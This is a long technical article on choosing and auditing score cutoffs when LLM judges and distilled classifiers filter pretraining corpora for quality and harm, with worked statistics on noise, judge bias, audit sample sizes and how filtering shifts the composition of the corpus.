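The documents that both of these judges put in their top tenth have a mean true quality of 1.76. Those that only one of them puts there have a mean of 0.99, which is still much higher than the pool's mean. A team that cares about average quality can therefore tolerate this instability. It is a bigger problem when individual documents matter, such as when the filter must exclude instructions for making a weapon.

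Real classifiers can also disagree widely. *Nemotron-CC* (2024), which describes a large web corpus, compares the pages that two quality classifiers selected from the same crawl. Only 368 web domains were in both classifiers' top 1,000. One classifier scored educational value and the other informativeness, so the disagreement reflects their different criteria as well as their errors. The paper combines the classifiers to find more good documents.

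### FineWeb-Edu's cut of 3

To build FineWeb-Edu, Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues had Llama 3 70B score 460,000 web pages for educational value from 0 to 5 (*The FineWeb Datasets*, 2024). They trained a classifier on most of these scores and ran it over FineWeb's 15 trillion tokens. To choose a cut, they trained models with 1.71 billion parameters on 28 billion tokens from each filtered version.

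A cut of 3 gave the best average benchmark result. It was a compromise between performance on tests of knowledge and reasoning and performance on other tests such as HellaSwag, in which a model chooses the most sensible continuation of a passage. *GneissWeb* (2025) reports that a cut of 3 left 1.3 trillion tokens, while a cut of 2 left 5.4 trillion.

In a longer test with 350 billion tokens, a cut of 3 raised accuracy over no educational filter from 33% to 37% on MMLU, a set of exam questions, and from 46% to 57% on ARC, a set of science questions. This is evidence that filtering helps, but the test didn't compare 3 with other cuts. The shorter runs did compare cuts, but they used too little text to go through even a small set of kept documents, and the best cut can depend on how much compute the final training run will use.

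Hugging Face's *FineWeb-Edu classifier* page reports how the classifier and Llama scored 46,867 pages held out from training. The shares below are calculated from those counts.

| Cut | Pages the classifier keeps | Pages Llama would keep | Classifier's kept pages that Llama would also keep | Llama's kept pages that the classifier also keeps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 31.3% | 31.3% | 77.5% | 77.5% |
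| 3 | 7.5% | 9.3% | 76.3% | 61.7% |
| 4 | 1.0% | 2.0% | 62.9% | 32.9% |

The classifier gives fewer high scores than the judge it imitates, so a cut chosen for the judge's scores keeps fewer pages when applied to the classifier's. A cut of 4 keeps half as many.

Penedo and colleagues report an F1 score of 82% at a cut of 3. F1 combines the shares in the last two columns, and it is only 68% for the kept pages. The published figure seems to be an average of this and the 97% for rejected pages, which are much easier to get right because most pages score low. All these figures measure agreement with Llama rather than precision, and measuring precision requires new judgments of the kept pages.

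The classifier produces a continuous score, which the team rounded before applying the cut, so a cut of 3 keeps pages with raw scores of about 2.5 or higher. Anyone who reuses the filter and applies a cut of 3 to the raw scores would keep a smaller share of pages, somewhere between 1.0% and 7.5%.

### How newer projects set their cuts

Some developers still use the original cutoff. *EngGPT2* (2026), for example, uses FineWeb-Edu with its cutoff of 3, which removes about 92% of FineWeb.

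A cutoff of 3 does not transfer to other filters, however. For its PDF corpus, Hugging Face used almost the same educational rubric with a newer judge and a new classifier. A raw-score cutoff of 1.5 kept 6.5% of documents, close to the share of web pages that the older classifier keeps at 2.5. For the final educational subset, the company kept the top 10% of documents in each language instead of setting one cutoff for all languages.

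Hugging Face had also tried stricter cuts on the rubric that gives higher scores to advanced material, and benchmark results got worse. It suggests that its benchmarks tested no expert knowledge. If so, the result is weak evidence about whether the stricter cuts selected better documents.

*Edu-QuRating* (2026) filtered a version of FineWeb-Edu a second time, keeping documents that scored above the median on each of factual accuracy, lesson engagement and pedagogical structure. The share kept depends on how closely the three scores agree. If the scores were normally distributed, the rule would keep 12.5% of documents if they were unrelated, 31% if each pair correlated at 0.7, and 50% if all three gave the same ranking.

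Other developers use several cuts to divide the documents into quality tiers, then repeat the better tiers more often during training. The *Beam Model Technical Report* describes this approach and notes that the classifier must then rank documents reliably across the whole range of scores. The collection that Minder and colleagues drew on had already repeated documents two to seven times in this way. With tiers, a small scoring error near a boundary changes how often a document appears but doesn't necessarily remove it.

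### Deriving the cut from the costs of errors

A team can also start from the costs of its mistakes. Suppose a document is either good or bad, and p is the probability that a document with a given score is good. Keeping the document has an expected cost of (1 − p) × the cost of wrongly keeping one. Dropping it has an expected cost of p × the cost of wrongly dropping one. Keeping is the better choice when

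p > cost of wrongly keeping ÷ (cost of wrongly keeping + cost of wrongly dropping).

If "good" in the running example means a true quality above 1, the cuts are as follows.

| Cost of wrongly keeping a document, relative to wrongly dropping one | Lowest acceptable p | Cut | Kept fraction |
|---|---|---|---|
| One third | 25% | 1.05 | 23% |
| Equal | 50% | 2.00 | 7.9% |
| Three times | 75% | 2.95 | 1.8% |

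The team can estimate p from the careful labels. If scores are whole numbers, the estimate for each score is the share of labeled documents with that score that are good. About 100 labels per score are enough to estimate p to within 10 percentage points. If scores are continuous, the team can fit a curve that predicts p from the score.

Often quality is a matter of degree. The team then needs a break-even quality, the true quality at which a document is just worth including. Reversing Kelley's formula converts this into a cut:

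cut = pool mean + (break-even quality − pool mean) ÷ shrinkage factor.

With a break-even quality of 0.8 in the running example, the cut is 1.6 and the filter keeps 13% of the pool. A cut of 0.8 would be too low, because a document with that score has an expected quality of only 0.4. If the judge were noisier and the shrinkage factor were 0.2, the correct cut would be 4.0 and the filter would keep only 3.7%. With a noisier judge, the filter should therefore keep fewer documents if the break-even quality is above the pool mean, and more if it is below the mean, as when the filter removes only the worst documents.

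How much a false alarm or a missed document matters depends on what the team does with the documents it flags. Minder and colleagues mainly used harm scores to decide which documents should receive a short comment expressing the values they wanted the model to learn. They knew that their classifier raised many false alarms, but each one only added a comment, averaging 53 tokens, to harmless text, whereas a missed document got no comment. They therefore chose a cut of 3 to favor coverage. They used the same cut to exclude documents from a comparison model's training data, where each false alarm removed a whole harmless document. That use would justify a stricter standard for flagging.

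Raising the cut may not be enough when the highest scores are unreliable. Minder and colleagues confirmed only 2.7% of the top harm scores in their audit. At that rate, a team that wants to remove only severe documents should remove this top-scoring group only if missing a severe document is at least 36 times as bad as losing one that is not severe.

A team can also build its preference for catching harmful documents into the scores before choosing a cut, as Maini and colleagues did when they took the higher of two harm scores. Also lowering the cut would then count that preference twice, unless the team had estimated p for the combined score.

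Hugging Face used a similar approach to decide which language a PDF was in. A model labeled 20,000 documents per language, and the company chose each cut to maximize a measure that gave precision much more weight than recall. It also required at least 90% precision and at least 10% recall. Documents that failed for one language could still pass for another, so a wrong rejection did less harm than deleting the document would have.

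### A fixed score or a fixed fraction

A fixed cutoff score suits a standard that should not depend on the rest of the pool, such as a limit on harmful content. If the pool's mean true quality in the running example rose from 0 to 1, a cutoff of 1.81 would correctly keep 28% of documents instead of 10%. But the kept fraction would also rise if a new version of the judge were more lenient.

A fixed fraction gives a predictable amount of text and is unaffected by uniform changes in leniency, so it is useful across languages when the judge may be harsher in some than in others. But it keeps the same share of a poor pool as of a good one. In a harm filter, it can force the removal of harmless documents, as probably happened when Reddy and colleagues set a quota of 20% for a collection with little overtly harmful text.

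A reasonable compromise is to derive a cutoff score from the costs and then monitor the fraction of documents it keeps. If that fraction changes, rescoring a fixed set of reference documents will help show whether the judge or the pool has changed. If the team uses a fixed fraction instead, it can set the cutoff from a random sample. With a sample of 10,000 documents, a cutoff meant to keep 10% will keep between about 9.4% and 10.6% of the full pool 95% of the time.

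### Comparing several cuts

Developers often train small models on data filtered at several cuts and choose the cut with the best benchmark result. If the results differ only slightly, this repeats the winner's curse.

Before building FineWeb-Edu, Penedo and colleagues tested 16 simple rules for removing web pages, such as a minimum average line length. Models trained on the remaining pages had average accuracies from 42.03% to 42.93%. If the rules were all equally good, random variation with a standard deviation of about 0.25 points would produce that range, and the top rule would look about 0.45 points better than it was. One rule, which removed pages with short lines, scored 42.12%. A version that seems to have removed a random half of those pages scored 42.93%, the highest result. It is hard to see why removing half of the pages would help so much more than removing all of them, so chance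 probably explains much of the gap. The team did not adopt either version.

Reddy and colleagues tested removing different fractions of the training documents based on their LLM judge's scores. At each fraction, they trained a small Llama model three times and measured how often it complied with harmful requests under attack.

| Examples removed | Successful attacks | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
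| 0% | 38.0% | 1.5 |
| 5% | 36.3% | 1.9 |
| 10% | 35.0% | 1.5 |
| 20% | 39.0% | 1.6 |
| 40% | 43.0% | 2.5 |

The paper concludes that the judge finds harmful examples up to about 10% and then starts to remove examples that may support safety. The improvement at 10% is weak evidence for this, because even if all five fractions were equally good, the lowest result would on average be about 2 points below its true value. The increase between 10% and 40% is harder to attribute to chance. But if only about 5.4% of the examples scored above 0, nearly all the removals beyond 5.4% were random, and we can learn little from the comparison about how well the judge ranks examples.

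It is safer to choose a cut first by weighing the harm of keeping a bad document against the harm of discarding a good one, then train models at that cut and at one on either side, with several random seeds for each. The team should report the kept fraction, the expected true quality and the benchmark result for all three. If a neighboring cut does better by no more than the variation between seeds, there is little reason to switch. If the team switches, it should measure the new cut's advantage again with new training runs and test questions that weren't used to choose it.

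## Checking the kept documents with fresh judgements

The scores used to select the documents can't reliably measure the quality of those kept, because documents whose scores were too high by error were more likely to pass the cut. The overstatement formula predicts how far their true quality falls below their scores, but this prediction depends on score and quality being related in the same way at the top of the scale as elsewhere. A team can test this by judging a random sample of the kept documents again.

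### Drawing the sample

The team should fix the cutoff before drawing a random sample from the documents that passed. In the running example, the true quality of the kept documents has a standard deviation of 0.76. Dividing this by the square root of the number of labels gives the standard error, the typical gap between the sample's mean and the mean of the whole kept set.

| Labeled documents | Standard error of the mean | 95% interval |
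|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.076 | ±0.15 |
| 400 | 0.038 | ±0.07 |
| 1,600 | 0.019 | ±0.04 |

The number of kept documents hardly matters, so 400 labels are as informative about 100 million documents as about 100,000. Random errors in the labels add some uncertainty, and if they had a variance of 0.5, the standard error with 400 labels would be 0.052. Twenty-five labels would be enough to distinguish a true mean of 1.24 from the 2.48 implied by the scores, but comparing two similar filters takes hundreds.

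The labels the team collected to measure the judge are of limited use here. Of 300 documents drawn from the whole pool, only about 30 would pass a cut that keeps the top tenth. If the team also used those labels to revise the judge's prompt, the labels no longer test the judge fairly. Arawjo (2026) warns in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* that even informal adjustments, such as reading a few disagreements and rewording the prompt, make the judge look more accurate on those items than it is on others.

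The readers should not see the scores or know which documents passed. One way to arrange this is to shuffle 400 kept documents together with 400 rejected ones. Comparing the two groups also cancels any uniform leniency in the readers. In the running example, the groups differ by 1.38 points in true quality, with a standard error of 0.06.

A team can label a larger share of some groups than of others if it weights the results afterwards. *DiagramBank* (2026) describes an audit of 500 images from a filtered collection of about 57,000 schematic diagrams. Images had entered the collection by four routes, depending on how far the models in the filter agreed, and the audit oversampled the doubtful routes. An annotator who could not see the route or the models' verdicts decided whether each image was a schematic. Precision ranged from 72.8% to 97.0% between routes and was 93.67% overall after weighting,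 compared with 88.4% unweighted. However, the largest route supplied 81% of the collection but only 100 of the labels, so the overall figure has a standard error of 1.8 percentage points, against 1.1 for a simple random sample of 500.

### Who should judge the sample

In the running example, the kept documents' scores are 1.24 points too high. Fresh judgements from the same judge, a different judge and human readers would each reveal a different part of this overstatement.

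| Fresh judgement | Mean | Share of the overstatement revealed |
|---|---|---|
| Same distilled classifier | 2.48 | 0% |
| Same LLM judge, same prompt | 1.86 | 50% |
| Different LLM judge, reworded prompt | 1.49 | 80% |
| Unbiased human readers | 1.24 | 100% |

The differences between rows show how much each source of error adds to the overstatement. Run-to-run luck adds 0.62 points, errors specific to the judge and its prompt add 0.37, and bias common to all LLM judges adds 0.25.

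When the two scorers' errors are equally large, the share of the score inflation that rescoring reveals is 1 minus the correlation between those errors. Rescoring with the same judge is therefore useful only to the extent that its errors are random. Yang, Hou and Yang (2026) found in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* that polling one judge repeatedly adds little when its errors are correlated.

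A different judge may share more errors than the running example assumes. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had LLM judges choose the better of two chatbot answers and compared their mistakes. Across ten judges built from small open models, the average correlation between errors was 0.21, close to the running example's 0.2. Three leading commercial models (GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5) were right 91 to 93% of the time, but their errors correlated at 0.56, and they made the same mistake together 7.7 times as often as they would have by chance. By the rule above, auditing one such model with another would reveal only 44% of the overstatement. This is a rough estimate, because choosing the worse of two answers is a different kind of error from giving a document too high a score.

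Choosing a judge from another company did not help much in that study. Errors correlated at 0.42 between leading models from different providers and at 0.40 among three of Google's Gemini models. The correlation was only 0.07 between a leading model and a small open one, which is encouraging for the usual audit, where a strong model checks a small classifier. But a distilled classifier learns some of its teacher's mistakes, so the auditing model should be unrelated to the judge that labeled the classifier's training data.

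Adding more judges is a poor substitute for human readers. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence followed from another, and compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people. The nine gave about as much information as two independent judges. When they were unanimous, they matched the human majority 90.9% of the time. Nine equally accurate but independent judges would almost never have been unanimously wrong. Some of the items also divided the human readers, so not every mismatch is a clear mistake. Still, a team that accepts unanimous verdicts as correct could miss an error rate of several percent.

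### Correcting a large judge-scored sample with human labels

Human readers are slow and LLM judges are biased, but a team can combine them. Prediction-powered inference, which Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023, uses a small set of human labels to correct the average of a much larger set of machine scores:

estimate = mean human label + w × (mean judge score of all rescored documents − mean judge score of the labeled documents).

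The weight w depends on how well the judge predicts the labels. Suppose a different judge rescores 10,000 kept documents and gives them an average of 1.49. People label a random 400 of these and give them an average of 1.20, while the judge's average for the same 400 is 1.43. That is 0.06 below the judge's average for all 10,000, which suggests that the labeled documents are slightly worse than the full set and that the human average is probably a little low. The right weight for this judge is 0.36, which raises the estimate from 1.20 to 1.22. If the judge were too lenient by the same amount on every document, the estimate would be the same, because the leniency would raise both judge averages equally and cancel.

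The original method used a weight of 1, which amounts to subtracting the judge's average error on the labeled documents from its overall average. In this example, that weight would give a standard error of about 0.05, worse than the 0.038 from the human labels alone. The later version, PPI++, estimates the best weight from the data.

The benefit depends on ρ², the squared correlation between judge scores and human labels. Arawjo gives this formula, in which n is the number of human labels and N is the total number of judged documents:

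equivalent number of human labels = n ÷ (1 − ρ²(1 − n/N)).

| Judge used with 400 human labels, 10,000 kept documents scored | ρ² among kept documents | Equivalent human labels |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 400 |
| Original judge's selection scores | 0.14 | 464 |
| A different judge, equally accurate | 0.31 | 567 |
| A stronger judge, with a quarter of the error variance and independent errors | 0.70 | 1,220 |

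Based on simulations, Arawjo recommends a ρ² of at least 0.4 and considers a judge below 0.2 too poor to use. The different judge in the table meets that recommendation in the whole pool, with a ρ² of 0.5, but not among the kept documents, where quality varies less and ρ² is only 0.31. A team planning an audit should therefore estimate ρ² from kept documents. The savings may also be limited. *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* (Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, 2024) proves that when a judge is no more accurate than the model it evaluates, no correction method can reduce the number of true labels needed by more than half. This result concerns testing models rather than grading documents, but it is a reason not to expect a few dozen labels to replace thousands.

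Arawjo advises at least 30 human labels per group and treats 15 as the minimum. The correction also requires the team to choose the labeled documents at random from the set it wants to grade. Labels from the whole pool would not work, because the original judge's errors average zero there but 1.24 among the kept documents. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found that error rates can transfer badly from one set of answers to another even without such selection. Fiedler measured a judge's accuracy as its detection rate minus its false-alarm rate, which is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for a useless one. On the same set of biology questions, one judge scored 0.38 when grading one model's answers and 0.09 when grading another's. Applying the same correction to both models reversed their ranking.

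The correction is needed even when the judge agrees closely with people, because such a judge can still consistently favor one of the groups being compared. In Arawjo's simulations of pass/fail scores, a judge with a kappa of 0.81 against human labels led to false findings of a difference about 37% of the time, when the intended rate was 5%. In another simulation, Arawjo compared two versions of a tool that writes feedback on practice job interviews, using a judge that favored long text. The version that wrote shorter feedback was truly better by 1.5 points out of 25, but the judge scored it 0.08 points lower. Adding fifteen human labels per version corrected the estimated gain to 1.43 points, with an interval from 0.53 to 2.32. The same problem would arise when comparing two document filters that select pages of different lengths.

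### The classifier audit in *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*

Minder and colleagues published one of the few audits of a filter for a large pretraining corpus. They had Claude Opus 4.6 rescore samples of the documents that the *Safety Pretraining* classifier had flagged with a harm score of 3 or more.

| Classifier score | Documents audited | Claude's verdict |
|---|---|---|
| 5 (severe) | 975 | 2.7% also scored 5; 61% scored 0 or 1 |
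| 4 | 1,000 in total with score 3 | 98% scored lower than 4 |
| 3 | 1,000 in total with score 4 | 85% scored lower than 3 |

Claude rescored 1,000 documents that had scored 3 or 4 and raised only three of them to a 5. Typical false positives among the top-scoring documents were WHOIS lookups (records of who registered a web address), lists of piracy keywords, spam written for search engines, chemical safety data sheets, and source code.

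The 2.7% corresponds to about 26 documents. If the sample was random, the share in the whole top-scoring group is probably between 1.8% and 3.9%. The filter's precision is a different quantity, because the cut was at 3 and a document that Claude moved from 5 to 3 would still count as harmful. When the results are weighted by how common each score was, between about 10% and 38% of all flagged documents would remain at 3 or above on Claude's scale. The 38% assumes that Claude gave at least a 3 to every document the classifier had scored 4, so the true share is probably well below it.

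The audit also included no human readers, so Claude's verdicts are the only evidence. The rubric lists private data under score 5, and a WHOIS record can include the name and address of a website's owner. Some of the apparent false alarms may therefore be disagreements about the rubric.

### Rarity, selection and systematic error

At least three things could have produced such a low figure. One is that severe documents are rare. Suppose 1% of a pool is harmful, and a classifier detects 90% of the harmful documents and wrongly flags 5% of the others. In 10,000 documents, it will flag 90 of the 100 harmful ones and 495 of the 9,900 harmless ones. Only 90 of the 585 flagged documents are harmful, so the precision is about 15%. The same classifier could have much higher or lower precision in a pool with a different share of harmful documents.

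| Truly harmful share of the pool | Harmful documents flagged, per 10,000 | Harmless documents flagged, per 10,000 | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 900 | 450 | 67% |
| 1% | 90 | 495 | 15% |
| 0.1% | 9 | 500 | 2% |

The classifier in the audit gave a 5 to 1.0% of all documents, so its false 5s made up slightly less than 1% of the corpus. If 0.03% of the corpus was truly severe, a classifier that detected 90% of severe documents and wrongly gave a 5 to 1% of the others would have produced about the same result.

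Selection on noise is another possible cause. Even if the classifier had no particular weakness, the documents it scored highest would tend to be those it overrated most. Claude couldn't raise a score of 5, the maximum, but it could have raised the 3s and 4s to a 5 and almost never did. Regression to the mean predicts this, because nearly all the documents in the corpus have low scores, so most of those wrongly given a 3 or 4 should have scored lower.

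The classifier's systematic errors are the remaining cause. The false alarms the team lists belong to recognizable types of text, several of which contain alarming words in a harmless context. A safety data sheet, for instance, describes poisoning and burns to prevent them. If the classifier overrates safety data sheets in general, it will flag a large share of them no matter how many it scores.

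The audit cannot show how much each of these causes contributed to the result. To estimate how rare severe documents are, the team would have to label a random sample that includes low-scoring documents. To separate chance from systematic error, it could train a second classifier on the same labels with a different random seed. A 5 from only one of the two classifiers would be largely due to chance in training, while harmless documents that got a 5 from both would suggest an error in the labels or a weakness the classifiers share. Labeling random safety data sheets and WHOIS records, regardless of score, would show directly how often the classifier misjudges them.

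A second opinion on each flagged document helps with rarity and chance errors. For a systematic error, adding examples of the misjudged type to the classifier's training data is better, because otherwise the filter will keep removing that type of text.

### Why the rejected documents need labels too

Minder and colleagues point out that their audit covered only documents with scores of 3 or more, so it does not measure how many harmful documents the classifier missed. An audit of a quality filter has the same limitation if the team labels only the documents the filter kept. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari (2026) proved in *Finite-Sample Coverage Audits for High-Recall Candidate Generation* that labels from the selected set alone cannot establish any useful limit on what the filter missed, because two pools could have identical selected documents and completely different rejected ones, and the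 audit would give the same result for both.

Medical researchers call a related problem verification bias. Doctors usually recommend a biopsy only to men whose blood test for prostate cancer is above a threshold, so they learn little about cancers in men below it. *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* explains that checking only positive results makes a test's detection rate look too high. In the example with 1% prevalence, a team that labeled only the 585 flagged documents would find 90 harmful ones and no misses, and might conclude that the classifier detects every harmful document.

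Labeling rejected documents is practical for a typical quality filter because wrongly rejected documents are common. In the running example, 5.9% of the rejected documents belong in the true top tenth, so a random 400 would include about 24 of them. From those labels, the team could estimate that the filter keeps between 39% and 59% of the true top tenth, and the actual figure is 47%.

Checking is much harder when the harm is rare. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari proved that ruling out m missed documents among N₀ rejected ones takes on the order of N₀/m labels, even for an adaptive audit that also labels every selected document. If a random sample of n documents contains no harmful ones, the harmful share is below about 3/n with 95% confidence.

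In the corpus of Minder and colleagues, about 477 million documents scored below 3. If Claude read 3,000 of them and found none severe, the unflagged text could still contain 477,000 severe documents. By the audit's rates, the flagged text contains only about 190,000, so the 3,000 labels would show only that the classifier catches at least 28% of severe documents. Showing that it catches at least 90% would take about 68,000 labels, with no severe documents among them. A strong model could score that many, but people would have to check whatever it flagged. Sampling more heavily just below the cut, where misses are most likely, reduces the number of labels needed. The team still has to sample the lowest scores, because they cover most of the corpus and even a tiny rate of misses there would leave many severe documents.

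The passed and failed groups also need to be weighted by their shares of all the items filtered. *RARE* (2026), which describes a benchmark for document search, reports a human check of an LLM filter that covered equal numbers of passed and failed items. In one filtering stage, 69 of the 120 failed items were truly faulty, as were 8 of the 120 passed ones. The reported recall of 89.6% is 69 out of 77, which is correct only if the filter fails half of all items. If it failed a tenth, with the same proportion of faulty items in each group, recall would be 49%.

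### Why the scores look uninformative among kept documents

A team that labels only the kept documents is also likely to underrate its judge, because the correlation between score and true quality falls from 0.71 in the whole pool to 0.38 in the top tenth. Statisticians call this range restriction. Keeping only the top tenth reduces the variance of the scores from 2 to 0.34, but the variance of true quality falls only from 1 to 0.58, because documents with the same score still differ in quality as much as before.

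The slope of the line that predicts quality from score is 0.5 in both the kept documents and the whole pool, so it is the better figure to compare. However, estimating it from kept documents takes about six times as many labels for the same precision. With 400 labels, the 95% interval would be 0.5 ± 0.12 for kept documents and 0.5 ± 0.05 for documents from the whole pool.

If the team has only the restricted correlation r, it can estimate the correlation in the whole pool from the spread of the scores, which it knows for every document:

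correlation in the pool = r × u ÷ √(1 + r²(u² − 1)),

where u is the standard deviation of scores in the pool divided by that in the kept set. Here u is 2.43, and a correlation of 0.38 converts back to 0.71. With 400 labels, the converted figure would be uncertain, ranging from about 0.60 to 0.79.

The conversion assumes that the slope and the scatter around the line are the same throughout the pool. This assumption fails at the top of the scale if the judge makes unusually large errors on some types of document, because those documents collect there. If the slope among kept documents is clearly below the slope in a random sample of the pool, range restriction cannot explain the difference, and the team should read the highest-scoring documents to find out what they have in common.

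## How the filter tilts the corpus towards what the judge overrates

An audit measures how good the kept documents are, but not what kinds of document the filter kept. A set that passes the audit can still have a much larger share of formal prose, or a much smaller share of recipes, than the pool it came from. Part of that shift may reflect real differences in quality, and the rest comes from stable bias in the judge.

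### The distribution of the kept documents

Bayes' rule gives the composition of the kept set. For any feature x, such as a genre or a source,

share of kept documents with x = share of the pool with x × chance that a document with x passes ÷ kept fraction.

Suppose recipes make up 5% of a pool of a million documents, and the filter keeps 10% of the pool but only 4% of the recipes. It then keeps 2,000 recipes among 100,000 documents, so their share falls from 5% to 5% × 4% ÷ 10% = 2%. For a continuous feature such as length, the same calculation uses densities instead of shares.

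A hard cut changes the share of every feature whose documents pass at a different rate from the corpus as a whole. The feature need not appear in the rubric or be visible to the judge. If a judge overrates long pages and one website publishes mostly long pages, that website's share will grow even if the judge never sees a web address.

A group's pass rate depends on its true quality, on the judge's bias toward it and, as with the textbooks and forum posts, on how noisy its scores are. Bias alone can change the pass rate a lot.

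### Why a modest bias grows at a strict cut

Suppose half the documents in the pool are formal and half are casual, with the same distribution of true quality. The judge scores a casual document half a standard deviation (0.71 points in the running example) lower than a formal document of equal quality.

| Formal documents that pass | Casual documents that pass | Ratio | Formal share of the kept set |
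|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 31% | 1.6 | 62% |
| 10% | 3.7% | 2.7 | 73% |
| 1% | 0.24% | 4.2 | 81% |
| 0.1% | 0.017% | 6.1 | 86% |

The ratio grows because a larger share of the passing documents score just above the cutoff when it is stricter. Lowering every score by half a standard deviation removes the documents that passed by less than that. These make up 38% of the passing documents when half of all documents pass, 63% when a tenth pass and 76% when a hundredth pass.

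The bias would be easy to overlook in the pool, where style explains only 6% of the variance in scores. It would also be hard to detect from the average quality of the kept documents. In the second row of the table, nearly three quarters of the kept documents are formal, but their mean true quality is still 1.32. It would rise only to 1.36 if the team removed the bias and kept the same number of documents.

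A harm filter that removes only the top 1% of documents by score barely changes the balance between two common styles, but it can remove nearly all of a small genre that the judge scores far too high. If the judge scored chemical safety data sheets three standard deviations too high for harm, a cutoff that removed 1% of ordinary pages would remove about 75% of the data sheets.

### Noise averages out but the tilt does not

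If the judge scored the pool again, run-to-run noise would change which documents passed, but the mix of styles would stay almost the same. Noise that is equally large for every kind of text does not favor one kind over another. With 10,000 kept documents, chance typically moves the formal share by about 0.4 percentage points, and with 100 million by about 0.004. The bias in the second row moves it by 23 points however many documents are kept.

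Averaging repeated scores strengthens the tilt. It reduces the scores' standard deviation, so the same bias of 0.71 points is larger in comparison. If the team averaged away all the run-to-run noise in the running example and kept a tenth of the formal documents, the ratio would rise from 2.7 to 3.2. The kept documents would be better on average, but a larger share of them would be formal.

### Berkson's paradox

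Selection can also create correlations that do not exist in the pool. Suppose true quality in the running example is the sum of two unrelated merits, factual accuracy and clear writing, each with a variance of 0.5. Among the top tenth of pages by score, the correlation between the two merits is −0.26, and with a perfect judge it would be −0.71. The correlation is negative because a badly written page needs something else, such as unusual accuracy, to score in the top tenth, while a well-written page can do so with ordinary accuracy.

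Statisticians call this Berkson's paradox, after Joseph Berkson, who described it in hospital data in 1946. A developer who studied only the kept documents might conclude that good writers are careless with facts. A model trained on those documents could learn the same false pattern.

The paradox also applies to a document's true quality and the judge's bias towards its style. When a tenth of the formal documents pass, those that pass have a mean true quality of 1.24. The casual documents that pass average 1.54, because they had to make up for the lower scores the judge gives their style. The formal style, which the judge overrates, therefore looks worse after filtering, even though the two styles are equally good in the pool.

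The effect depends on the filter adding the merits together. If the filter instead sets a separate cutoff for each merit, as *Edu-QuRating* did with its three criteria, merits that were unrelated before filtering stay unrelated afterwards, provided the judge's errors on them are unrelated too.

### What LLM judges overrate

The evidence that judges overrate length is mixed. In *MMReview* (2025), LLM peer reviewers gave higher scores to longer scientific papers, out of line with human reviewers. But in *DEER* (2025), length had little association with judge scores across 800 research reports by AI agents, and most judges in *Evaluating and Mitigating LLM-as-a-judge Bias in Communication Systems* (2025) scored verbose answers slightly lower than clean ones. The choice of judge may explain part of the disagreement. *Judging the Judges* (2026) reports that length bias differs between model families,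 so a correction tuned on one provider's judge may fail on another's. It also found style bias, apparently related to markdown formatting, ranging from 0.10 to 0.76. None of these studies scored ordinary web pages, so a team would need to measure its own judge's biases on them.

Judges may also overrate text that they or related models wrote, which matters because fine-tuning data and a growing part of the web are AI-written. In *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026) had 12 models check one another's work against criteria that a program could verify. When code failed a test, GPT-5 was 20 times as likely to wrongly mark it as passing if the code was its own rather than an unrelated model's. GPT-5 was an extreme case, as the ratio was between 0.8 and 2.2 for ten of the 12 judges. On a separate instruction-following test, a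 majority vote of five judges reduced the bias but did not eliminate it.

Much of what looks like self-preference may be a lack of ability. A model that got a question wrong is likely to have trouble recognizing a wrong answer to it, whoever wrote the answer. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, therefore compared how often judges voted for their own wrong answers with how often they voted for another model's wrong answers to the same questions. Controlling for this difficulty accounted for about 90% of the self-preference that earlier methods had measured. The damage to a filter is similar either way, because it lets through the mistakes the judge itself would make. A more capable judge would help if the cause is a lack of ability, whereas a judge from another model family would help if the original judge truly prefers its own text.

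A label saying who wrote a document can bias a judge even when the text has no recognizable style. In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026), ten models scored sets of story constraints, which contain no recognizable prose style. Self-preference disappeared when the models judged blind. A set's score rose when the researchers labeled it as the judge's own and fell when they labeled it as another's, regardless of who had chosen it. Removing any statement of which model wrote a document before scoring it is an easy precaution.

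AI-written text scores high, but how much of that reflects quality is less clear. *It's All Training* (2026) describes SYNTH, a corpus that language models wrote from Wikipedia articles. SYNTH averaged 2.23 on the FineWeb-Edu classifier, compared with 1.64 for Wikipedia and 1.21 for FineWeb, based on 100 documents from each. SYNTH consists largely of questions with worked answers, so it may really be more educational. But the comparison used only automatic scorers, so the one-point lead over ordinary web text could reflect quality, classifier bias or both.

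### What quality filters have done to web corpora

A small rise in the average score can greatly increase the number of pages that pass the filter. When Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz rewrote web pages in the style of Wikipedia, the mean FineWeb-Edu score rose by only 0.3 points, but about 6% of the pages went from failing a cut of 3 to passing it. Since the filter keeps only about 8% of FineWeb, this could increase the number of passing pages by as much as three quarters. With two similar classifiers from Nvidia, 5% and 7% of the pages went from failing to passing. Average scores rose in all 26 subject areas tested. Some of the rewritten pages may have been clearer than the originals, so these figures are an upper estimate of the bias.

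Filtering also shifts the mix of subjects. *CuraWeb* (2026) compared 50 million documents from each of five corpora across 27 subject areas and found that 19% of FineWeb-Edu was about science and 18% about health. An educational filter should favor science somewhat, so these shares alone do not show that the judge was wrong.

Wettig, Lo and colleagues (2025), in *Organize the Web*, measured how much of a filter's benefit comes from changing the mix. They sorted a corpus of 200 billion tokens into 24 topics and 24 formats, such as tutorials and academic writing, then recorded how the FineWeb-Edu filter changed the proportions. Next they built a training set with the same proportions but picked the documents within each category at random. Models with a billion parameters, trained on each version, had these average accuracies on nine benchmarks:

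| Quality filter | Unfiltered corpus | The filter's topic and format mix, random documents | Full filter | Share of the gain from the mix alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FineWeb-Edu | 51.6% | 53.8% | 54.2% | 84% |
| DCLM-fasttext | 51.6% | 52.8% | 55.1% | 35% |

DCLM-fasttext is a small classifier that selects text resembling a reference collection. The results suggest that the educational filter helped mainly by choosing subjects and formats that suit the benchmarks, and much less by finding the better pages within each category. The 84% is rough because it is the ratio of two small differences. An error of half a point in the middle column could move it anywhere from 65% to 104%.

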